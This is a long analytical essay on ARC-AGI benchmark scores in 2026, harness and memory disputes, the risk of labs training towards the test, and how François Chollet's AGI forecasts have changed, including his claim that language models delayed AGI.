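Cost per task and action efficiency measure different things, as the two o3 runs show. Both runs had the same experience, about three examples per puzzle, but one used 172 times as much computation. By Chollet's definition, the higher-compute run was more intelligent because it gained more skill from the same experience, even though it was far less efficient by cost per task.

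Astra used few moves but was expensive to run. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, slightly below the 99.9% Astra reached two effort settings lower. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency. It had expected humans to keep a lasting advantage, but found something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's rules generally plays it in about as few moves as people do.

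The human baseline is demanding in one way, because it leaves out anyone who did not complete the level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, but the people Astra beat were better than the typical participant. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which is hard to reconcile with Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90%.

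In another way, the baseline is lenient. The testers' bonus depended on finishing games, and their time was limited, so they had little reason to think for a minute to save one move when they could press a key and see what happened. Astra could reason at length before every move without lowering its score, and the $342 it spent on each game paid for that reasoning. If ARC Prize paid people for every move they saved, the median would probably fall and Astra's lead would shrink, though no one has measured by how much.

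## What do rising ARC scores say about how near general intelligence is?

Between March and September 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Whether that should make anyone expect AGI sooner depends on how good an indicator the test is. A good indicator changes before general ability does, or along with it. Developers can't change it much just by training for it, and people agree on what a result would mean before they see one. ARC Prize invites this use of its scores. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence.

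### Did scores move with general ability?

ARC-AGI-1 has the best record. Language models' scores on it stayed near zero through four years of enormous growth in model size, then jumped when reasoning models arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it the only benchmark of its time that precisely identified this change, and credits the first two ARC tests with signalling the advances that made AI coding tools a commercial success. ARC Prize is judging its own work, however. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was already public when o3's score jumped, so the test recorded the arrival of reasoning models more than it predicted it. That was still useful, because scores had stayed flat through years of improvement that many people mistook for progress towards AGI.

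ARC-AGI-3 scores are more doubtful evidence of how near general intelligence is. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, which says the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Either the test understated the model's abilities or it measured something those achievements didn't require.

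Astra then scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness, but it improved much less on other tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its general index. Astra made fewer false statements than Sol and did better on long pieces of knowledge work, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may not have lasted. OpenAI's own figures are more favorable. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* summarizes them as a gain of 10% to 20% over Sol on specialized tests.

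ARC Prize found that models either understand a game or don't, which helps explain the difference. A modest gain in ability can be enough for a model to work out a game's rules, and its score then jumps. The fast rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore probably exaggerates how fast general ability was improving.

### Training towards the test

Hidden tasks stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, whose test Chollet designed, describes how a laboratory could do this:

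1. It asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. The model solves them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. It repeats the cycle until the practice puzzles cover most kinds of rule.

If the hidden puzzles draw on 500 kinds of rule and a model has practiced 450 of them, it might score 90% even if it can't learn anything new at test time. Laboratories have a motive to train models this way, since *ARC Prize 2025* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC results alongside their models in 2025.

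ARC Prize concluded from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think that the model had learned from a good deal of ARC data. ARC files store each colour as a number, with 3 for green. The test prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning.

That conclusion is sound but limited. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and a model could pick up the colour code from ordinary web pages that discuss them. Knowing the code doesn't show that Google trained the model on imitation puzzles, or that the model would have scored lower without that knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* could not establish whether the overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helped. A more direct test is to change the code and see whether scores fall. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*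 (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary signs that models had overfitted to the standard colour code on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published few games and deliberately made the hidden ones different. It also tries to keep systems built for the games off the official leaderboard. It can refuse a special harness, but it can't see what a company trained its model on, so it can't confirm that Astra wasn't trained on practice games its developer made. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, which could mean that general ability had spread or that every leading laboratory had begun training on such games.

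ARC Prize also takes money from companies whose models it tests. It says five leading laboratories sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. When it announced the sponsorship, it set up an academic panel to audit its testing.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also reach the right answer by a rule that the puzzle's designer never intended. Mitchell's group studies this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format that each test one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that people did much better than GPT-4 on these puzzles. Two years later the best reasoning models had closed the gap, so Beger and colleagues asked the models to state their rules as well as draw the answers, and judged the rules by hand.

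In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common values, sorted them by colour number, and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and happened to give the right answer, but for a row coded 5, 8, 2 it would give 5 when the intended answer is 8.

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers that came from an unintended or wrong rule |
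|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

The models in this comparison worked from numbers and could run Python code, while the people saw pictures. Sorting colours by their numbers is more natural for a solver that sees only numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with numbers. The human figure is also uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. If all of those rules were shortcuts, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rest, it would be about 9%. The second assumption is much more plausible, so the difference is probably real, but it is less certain than it appears in the table.

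A score can also understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When o3 worked from pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but drew only 29.2% of the answers correctly. It often stated the right rule and then drew a grid of the wrong size.

Shortcuts make the 2025 grid scores less trustworthy as evidence of human-like abstraction, but they are a poor explanation of Astra's score on the games, where it finished nearly every level. After the first level of a game, players must apply the rule they inferred to new arrangements, where a wrong rule tends to fail. Opus 4.7, for example, won the first level of ka59 on a false theory and then got stuck.

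### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize originally barred handmade harnesses partly because of an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to look through its past moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way.

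The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with a special harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't quite prove that, because tr87 may also have been new to the researchers, who worked from three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). If so, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The experiment shows that Opus could read the grids and use the controls, because it nearly mastered tr87 through the same interface.

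In July, OpenAI made a different complaint, that the official test discarded its models' private reasoning between moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep this reasoning, and its own products preserve it, so the official score measured a model under conditions few customers would choose. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

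ARC Prize argues that a plain interface is fairer to competing companies and exposes weaknesses that a tailored one would hide. Its harness also lets a model carry its own notes forward. Deciding what to write down is part of playing well, and Astra did this better than earlier models.

Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* had also predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up inside commercial models, citing chain-of-thought reasoning, which outside researchers first tried on GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. Memory between moves fits that pattern.

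The Provider Adapter gives a better estimate of what an AI system can do in practice, while the Standard harness gives a fairer record of change over time. Comparing scores across the two produces a false trend. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. Within the same harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% without memory, and from roughly 38% (Sol's score on the public games) to nearly 100% with memory.

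Companies can also choose which run to publicize. A draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches its maximum-effort run, but the published version used a higher score from another effort level. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called OpenAI's changing figures "benchmaxxing", meaning repeated testing under different conditions until the score improves. Effort level hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but Astra's Standard harness scores vary so much that anyone quoting one should also give the effort level.

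### Is Astra AGI?

At the launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added that "it might be about this model". Live Science reports that Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement as the best model his organization had tested. But he also wrote that ARC Prize was not claiming it was AGI, and Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

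They could agree on every score and still disagree about the label, because, as the AGI Society points out, no generally accepted test for AGI exists. ARC Prize's main reason for withholding it is that the games are closed and deterministic. Both features make learning easier:

- In a deterministic game, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, so a player can learn a rule from one observation. A doctor who gives a drug to one patient and sees a recovery has learned very little about the drug.
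- In a closed game, every level has a winning position, and the player finds out at once when it has succeeded. Someone running a company or a research project may wait years to find out, and may have to decide what success means.

The games are also short. Designers aimed for games a person could finish in about 20 minutes, and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's results are strong evidence that a machine can match people at skills they learn in minutes, but much weaker evidence about skills that take people months, such as a trade or a foreign language. ARC Prize's definition of AGI includes those slower skills, because it covers any skill a human can acquire.

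ARC Prize had these reservations before it saw the score. The rules of the games were public in March, and ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and by that definition ARC scores matter less than results on realistic jobs. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several applications. A system that outperformed people at most such work would presumably score higher, but OpenAI's figure has no human score for comparison.

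### Do the goalposts move?

Critics can say that ARC Prize moves the goalposts by releasing a harder test whenever machines get close to passing the old one. They are partly right about launch scores. Designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI fails, and they kept already-solved tasks out of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets. A new version will therefore always start with low scores, just as a class would do badly on an exam made up only of questions it got wrong last year. The scores below 1% in March 2026 showed that the designers had found a weakness, but not how long it would take to fix.

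ARC Prize replies that its tests have changed but its goal has not. The goal is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls a moving target by definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes each version as a response to limits that progress on the previous one revealed. The release schedule supports this reply. In March 2026, when no leading model could reach 1%, ARC Prize already planned annual releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), so Astra's success was not its only reason to continue.

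Chollet had also set a condition for ending the series. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is clear but strict, since a machine might do almost everything better than people and still fail at some odd visual puzzle. No one can prove that the standard has been met, because designers can only report that they have stopped finding such tasks.

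By this standard, the most informative measurement is how long the weakness exposed by each version of ARC lasts. This has fallen from about five years for the first version to about five months for the third. Three intervals are too few for a precise forecast, and part of the acceleration comes from companies' growing interest in the benchmark. Few of them cared about ARC in 2020, but by 2025 a good score was worth advertising.

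A forecaster who takes low ARC scores as a sign that AGI is far off can't consistently dismiss high ones. Suppose that in March someone gave a 30% chance of AGI within ten years and a 20% chance that ARC-AGI-3 would saturate within one year. If they planned to lower the first figure to 25% if the test didn't saturate, they had to plan to raise it to 50% if it did, because the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 30%. Chollet accepted some of this in advance when he said, according to Semafor, that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

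### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize does not appear to have announced a format or release date for ARC-AGI-4. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so an annual schedule would put the fourth version in early 2027. In its September post, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", meaning AI that improves itself and AI that invents things without a fixed goal. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 simply as a test of open-ended innovation.

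This choice is also relevant to the charge of moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize had named innovation as a missing ability before Astra existed. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

Innovation will be hard to score because an invention has no answer key, whereas the designers of a grid puzzle know the right answer and the designers of a game know what counts as winning. ARC Prize will therefore need either human judges, who are slow and may disagree, or an automatic measure of success. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which the model has enough background knowledge and a program can check the results exactly. An automatically scored test meets the second condition, and a laboratory can meet the first by generating practice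 material, so making ARC-AGI-4 easier to score will also make it easier to train for.

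## How have Chollet's own estimates of the arrival date changed?

Chollet has greatly revised his public estimate of when AGI will arrive once. In August 2025 he cut it from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he still expected AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s. In September 2026 he said that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. He was correcting his forecast of how long the test would last, though some reporters treated this as a new AGI forecast.

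### 2017 and 2019: doubts about an explosion

Chollet first argued publicly about the pace of AI in a November 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that can design AI builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one again. His website lists the essay as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He seems to have softened the title, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published nine days after the essay, calls it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

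In the essay's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet held that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because a brain works only as part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. He also held that the environment currently limits what people achieve more than their brains do. This view can be reconciled with his current forecasts of general intelligence if "general" means as general as a human, which is all that ARC Prize's definition requires.

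On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example was science, which improves itself by producing better instruments and computers. He cited work in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries made over more than a century. The ratings stayed roughly flat over time, although the resources going into science had grown exponentially. Chollet concluded that each field gets exponentially harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries.

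The same evidence can support a faster forecast. Suppose each advance in a field takes twice as much research effort as the last. The field makes one advance every 15 years if effort doubles every 15 years, but one a year if companies can copy automated researchers and double the effort every year. Chollet would answer that experiments, chips and data can't double that fast. This disagreement affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive as well as what happens afterwards, because forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research will expect AGI sooner.

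Fridman also asked him about Sutton's claim that methods that exploit computation work best in the long run. Chollet agreed that this had been true for the previous 70 years but suspected it would not be for the next 70, because data was already becoming the bottleneck. He expected researchers to turn from scale to data efficiency.

### June 2024: conditions without a date

Chollet gave Patel no year for AGI in June 2024. Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI, and Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided the model's training had not tried to anticipate the test. He thought even such a model would probably be a huge milestone and not AGI itself. His definition of general intelligence was the same as in 2019: the ability to master new problems from very little data. He said he would change his mind about language models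 if he saw a critical mass of cases in which they adapted to truly new tasks, and he applied the same condition to any AI technique.

His other predictions that day were easier to check. Besides doubting that a language model would reach 80% within a year, he said there would be more software engineers in five years. He expected the people who merged deep learning with program search to win the ARC contest and make the most progress towards "near-term AGI". He also claimed that OpenAI had set AGI back by several years, which implies that it would have arrived sooner without language models but doesn't give a date when he expected it.

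### December 2024 and January 2025: o3

The o3 preview came six months later. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted the same day, Chollet called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no GPT model had shown. He wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

He did not attach a new AGI date to this. In comments Willison quotes, Chollet said the model still failed some very easy puzzles, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. He also expected it to score lower on ARC-AGI-2, potentially under 30%, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training.

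On 6 January 2025 Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". He thought a pass revealed little about how close a system was to a human. This was consistent with his position in 2024, when he had not claimed that solving ARC would amount to AGI. But "huge milestone" had given a very different impression of the test, and he called it the "simplest, most basic assessment" only after a machine had passed.

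### August 2025: from ten years to five

In an August 2025 interview, Chollet said that his estimate had gone from "ten years-ish" to "five-ish", which moved the expected date from the mid-2030s to about 2030. He said he shortened it because models had begun to adapt at test time, so the change followed from the condition he had given Patel.

In a talk that The Decoder reported on in 2025, Chollet named 2024 as the year research turned to test-time adaptation. He also contrasted the goal of automating tasks that people already do, which he associated with Marvin Minsky, with the goal of solving new problems without preparation, which he associated with John McCarthy. He favours McCarthy's goal, so his five-year forecast is for AI that can handle unfamiliar problems, not for the automation of most jobs.

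Chollet shortened his estimate without adopting the view that ever larger pretraining runs would produce AGI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". However, scale and adaptation are less separate than this suggests. OpenAI credited o3 partly to more computation, so the adaptation that impressed Chollet came partly from scaling something other than pretraining.

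Chollet halved his forecast because of a result that, by his own account, showed little about how close machines were to people. In 2024 he had described the machinery for deliberate reasoning as the hard and unobvious part of AGI. If he expected finding that machinery to take the longest, even a weak working version would remove much of the delay, which could explain the size of the change.

Many other forecasters moved the opposite way that year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin recalls that by late 2025 many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, partly because reasoning models didn't seem to generalize as widely as people had first hoped. Chollet had doubted that language models would adapt to new tasks at all, so the same models exceeded his expectations.

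### March 2026: ARC-AGI-6 or 7

In March 2026, the month ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet put AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, at about the time ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7 would appear. His August 2025 estimate of "five-ish" years gives almost the same date, so his forecast had not visibly changed after seven months of progress, including the steep rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores.

The two halves of the forecast are consistent. If ARC Prize releases one version a year, as it has planned to do up to the fifth, ARC-AGI-6 would come out in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030. Given Chollet's condition for ending the series, the March forecast can be read as a guess that in three or four more rounds the designers will run out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

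The ARC release schedule is an unreliable guide to progress in AI. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that a second version would come out later that year, but it came out in March 2025. A designer can also publish a test early or late for reasons unrelated to AI, such as money or staff.

### September 2026: what he revised

Chollet's September post was about how long a benchmark would last. Users of the discussion site Hacker News quoted it and an earlier post in replies to another user, intenex. In February, before ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet expected it to be saturated in "about one year". He wrote that leading models did very poorly "with a minimal harness", but that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as they had with ARC-AGI-2.

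In September he recalled being asked six months earlier when a leading model would saturate the test. He had answered "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted", so he concluded that the progress Astra represented had happened "about 2x faster" than he had expected. He added that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people.

The quoted post contains no AGI date, but Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report, reported that Chollet had brought his AGI forecast forward. It cited The Decoder, whose headline made the same claim. If he had halved the remaining wait, his March range of roughly 2030 to 2033 would have become 2028 to late 2029. He may well have moved his AGI date privately, and since he says progress will surprise people, he probably expects it to continue. But his words don't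 support any particular new year.

"Twice as fast" is debatable even as a statement about the benchmark alone. Chollet's February post referred to a minimal harness, and Astra did not saturate the test with the Standard harness. If that is the kind of harness he meant, his forecast of about a year could still prove right in early 2027. Chollet treated Astra's result as meeting the forecast, presumably because of its near-perfect score with the Provider Adapter.

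The forecast also depended on how hard companies targeted the test. If they targeted it more than Chollet expected, the early result partly reflects their priorities and is weaker evidence of general progress. One Hacker News reader also doubted that six months instead of a year was much of a miss, since a real surprise usually means being wrong by an order of magnitude. That objection is reasonable, because the forecast was a single offhand guess with no range.

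### Which predictions held?

Chollet's predictions are easier to judge together than one at a time. Some are his own, and one is ARC Prize's.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Learning from unlabelled data would bring incremental savings in labelled data | Pretraining on unlabelled text became the basis of language models |
| June 2024 | A language model was unlikely to score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3 scored 87.5% in six months, using 1,024 samples per task |
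| June 2024 | Scaling up pretraining would not produce the ability to adapt | GPT-4.5 reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| June 2024 | The leading ARC solvers would merge deep learning with program search | Test-time training won in 2024 and 2025, and commercial models later did better without an external search |
| June 2024 | There would be more software engineers in five years | Due in June 2029 |
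| December 2024 | o3 could score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released version scored about 3% |
| Before March 2026 | Action efficiency would keep dividing people from AI (ARC Prize) | Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year | A little over five months with the Provider Adapter, but not saturated in the Standard harness |

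Chollet's best-supported prediction is the one about pretraining. He also rejected Patel's suggestion that language models did badly because they received the grids as text, and that models trained on images would soon do much better. His view held up fairly well too, since o3 did far worse on the puzzles from Mitchell's group when it received them as pictures instead of numbers.

The ARC-AGI-2 forecast came true by a wide margin, though under different conditions from those he had in mind. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ARC Prize's figure was for the released model at its medium setting. The high-compute versions failed to answer or timed out on most tasks. His claim that smart people would score over 95% has not been fairly tested, because ARC Prize did not select its participants for ability.

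Chollet's timing errors have consistently been in the direction of expecting progress to take longer than it did. By his own reckoning, the third ARC test lasted half as long as he had expected, and the first was beaten in half the time he had already thought too short. Correcting for this would mean moving his AGI date earlier. The correction shouldn't be mechanical, though, because a laboratory can train towards a benchmark with fixed rules, but nobody knows how to train directly towards the ability to learn anything.

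Chollet's earliest misjudgment may also be his largest. In the 2019 interview he called unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, "clearly a very good idea" but not one he would work on. Less than a year later, GPT-3 showed how much a model could learn from unlabelled text. It scored zero on ARC, which fits his view of intelligence, but he had badly underestimated how useful such a model would be.

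Chollet's 2019 forecast that data would replace computation as the bottleneck has a mixed record. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026, even though the world's supply of AI computation was tripling every year, so companies were still short of computation. But he notes that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, as in programming. In fields without such feedback, the supply of good training signals seems to limit progress, much as Chollet expected.

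Chollet also made an argument about software engineering that has aged badly. He told Patel that if language models could develop software for problems they had never seen, "you would not need software engineers anymore", and he took the continued demand for engineers as evidence that the models couldn't. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, leading models often completed programming tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and tens of thousands of programmers were leaving them to do substantial projects alone. Companies still employ engineers, so employment was a poor test of what the models can do. A defender can say that these projects are less novel than they look, since AI companies train their models on programming more than on anything else. That may be true, but Chollet's argument relied on the demand for engineers, not on the novelty of the projects.

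### Did he follow a rule?

In a tweet that MIRI quoted in 2017, Chollet wrote: "Don't be overly attached to your views; some of them are probably incorrect." His change of mind about language models fits that advice. In June 2024 he said what would change his mind, which was evidence that they could adapt to new tasks. In December he said he had seen it, and by August 2025 he had shortened his estimate for that reason.

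Chollet's rule was loose, however, because he never said how many cases would make a critical mass, or how many years he would take off his estimate when he saw them. Someone using the same rule could have gone from ten years to eight, or to three. The condition about training was looser still, because outsiders can't tell how far a company anticipated the test set. Chollet could have dismissed the o3 result on the grounds that OpenAI had trained the model on public ARC tasks, but he did not.

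His response to Astra is harder to assess. A forecaster who thinks a test tracks progress towards AGI, and expects it to last a year, should normally move the AGI date at least a little earlier if the test lasts half as long. The main exception is a forecaster who attributes the whole surprise to targeting of the test. Chollet described it as faster progress, so by his own reasoning the date of around 2030 that he gave in March should now be somewhat earlier, but he would have to say by how much.

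### How his dates compare with others

Chollet's estimates are earlier than his reputation as a sceptic might suggest. In October 2025 the programmer and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade, or until about 2035, to make AI agents really work. By then Chollet had already moved his own estimate from about ten years away to around 2030. In December 2025 Karpathy tried newer coding agents and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

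Extending recent trends can produce startling forecasts for even sooner. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Wiblin says this length now doubles every four months, which would multiply it by 64 in two years. Starting from tasks of 12 to 24 hours in mid-2026, the trend would reach about 770 to 1,540 hours in mid-2028, or roughly five to nine months of full-time work.

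That is at least a year and a half before Chollet's date, but Chollet is forecasting a system that can learn any skill a person can. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning work, so its trend could continue until 2028 without showing whether such a system exists. METR also times people who have not seen the code before. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases, and at a tenth the range would shrink to two to four weeks.

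## Did large language models delay general intelligence?

Chollet has claimed that the boom in language models delayed AGI. In June 2024 he told Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years".

He gave two reasons. OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and the excitement it created had drawn people and money to language models and away from other ideas. He did not explain how he arrived at five to ten years. He also had some stake in this claim, since he worked for Google, a competitor of OpenAI, and was launching a prize for new ideas that day.

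### Did everyone move to language models?

Chollet said AI advanced faster in 2015 or 2016 than in 2024, despite having about a thousand times fewer researchers, because they explored more directions. By 2024, he said, everyone was working on variations of the same thing.

Taken literally, his figure makes it hard to argue that the number of researchers working on other approaches fell. If the field has grown a thousandfold and 99% of its researchers now work on language models, the remaining 1% are still ten times as many people as the whole field had in 2015. Program search would have fewer researchers than in 2015 only if its share of the field had fallen more than a thousandfold.

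A smaller share of the field's resources can still harm other approaches. Companies that buy chips and hire researchers for language models make both more expensive for everyone else, and researchers tend to move toward methods that are succeeding. Chollet told Patel that a benchmark becomes popular when one group makes a breakthrough on it and others try to beat that group. Nobody had made such a breakthrough on ARC. More than four years after ARC's release, Patel found that friends who were experienced machine-learning researchers had never heard of it.

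The best testimony for Chollet's view comes from Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the o1 reasoning model. He says that all the major laboratories are refining the same Transformer technology, and that researchers who want to work outside the mainstream struggle to find a place. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* gives his reasons. Companies must keep showing strong results to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips, and researchers earn so much that they don't want to risk their jobs on ideas that are unlikely to work. Tworek left to do risky research himself, so he may see the obstacles more sharply than colleagues who stayed.

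These incentives seem to matter more than researchers' belief in the method. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but a field can concentrate on one method even if most of its members think it is insufficient.

Neither Chollet nor Tworek measured how many researchers or how much money moved to language models, and the boom also brought people to Chollet's side. Mike Knoop was running half of Zapier in January 2022, when a paper on chain-of-thought prompting showed abilities in language models that he had not expected. He gave up his executive role to do AI research, which led him back to ARC. The contest he launched with Chollet in 2024 offered more than fifty times the roughly $20,000 offered in 2020. This is only one case, but here excitement about language models led to more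 funding for research into alternatives.

### Did the leading laboratories stop publishing?

Knoop complained to Patel that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's Gemini paper shared no technical detail. He was right about methods. OpenAI left out GPT-4's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. But both companies published results that Patel could cite, including a graph of GPT-4's progress on coding problems and translations Gemini made using a grammar book.

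Chollet blamed OpenAI for "single-handedly" causing this change, but Google, where he worked, chose to follow. He also said that the big laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing, because people publish only positive results. If so, other researchers missed useful information about what doesn't work.

The o3 preview shows how secrecy can keep outside researchers from learning how a system works. In comments that Willison quotes, Chollet recalled that Demis Hassabis had hinted in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, which he heads, was researching search over chains of thought. Eighteen months later Chollet could still only guess whether o3 worked that way, and he seems to have guessed wrong. The hint also weakens his other complaint, that the field was neglecting ideas such as combining search with deep learning, because it suggests that a leading laboratory was working on such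 a combination.

DeepSeek is the best counterexample to Chollet's complaint about publication. About four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company published a method for training one and released the model's weights. Its researchers also reported their failed attempt at tree search, the kind of negative result that Chollet said nobody published. OpenAI's secret lasted only a few months, but DeepSeek already knew that the goal was reachable, and a more obscure idea might stay hidden much longer.

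ARC Prize tried to restore openness by requiring winners to publish their solutions. It also planned a break between annual contests so that entrants could learn from one another. This appears to have worked, since the 2025 winners started from the method the 2024 winners published.

Chollet is right that sharing speeds up research, but secrecy alone can't easily explain a delay of five years or more. The date of AGI depends on when the first laboratory reaches it. That laboratory can use its own secrets, so secrecy slows it only by keeping it from learning what its rivals know.

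### Would the neglected ideas have worked?

The claim is true only if some neglected idea could have produced AGI five to ten years sooner with the money and talent that went to language models.

Chollet's later forecasts make a delay of five to ten years hard to believe. If AGI arrives in 2030, it would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without the delay. If it arrives in 2033, it would have arrived between 2023 and 2028. But in 2020 the best program search solved about a fifth of the first ARC test, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until late 2022. The claim fits better with his older estimate that AGI was about ten years away. Counted from 2024, that estimate gives a date of 2034, or between 2024 and 2029 without the delay. He could say that the boom set the field back several years and then made up some of that time, but then the net delay is smaller than he claimed.

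The best score on the first ARC test rose only slowly between 2020 and the 2024 contest, and part of that gain came from language models. This slow progress could mean either that program search lacked money or that it was simply difficult. Chollet told Patel that pure program search was still extremely close to the best result in 2024, although its solvers contained no deep learning. AlexNot, a later solver that works without a neural network, also did surprisingly well for its tiny cost. Both results suggest that program search had room to improve, but not that it was close to general intelligence.

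The ARC contests reward results by any method, so they give a rough test of which methods researchers choose. In 2024 and 2025 the winners used test-time training on pretrained networks. The comparison with program search isn't entirely fair, because the winners started from models on which companies had already spent heavily, while a team using program search had to build most of its tools itself.

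History offers some support for Chollet. Neural networks were a minority interest until 2012, when a network called AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom, so a method's neglect is weak evidence against it. But researchers worked on symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules, for decades before language models existed, and they did not reach AGI. They had far less computation for most of that time, so their failure doesn't settle whether a well-funded attempt would have succeeded.

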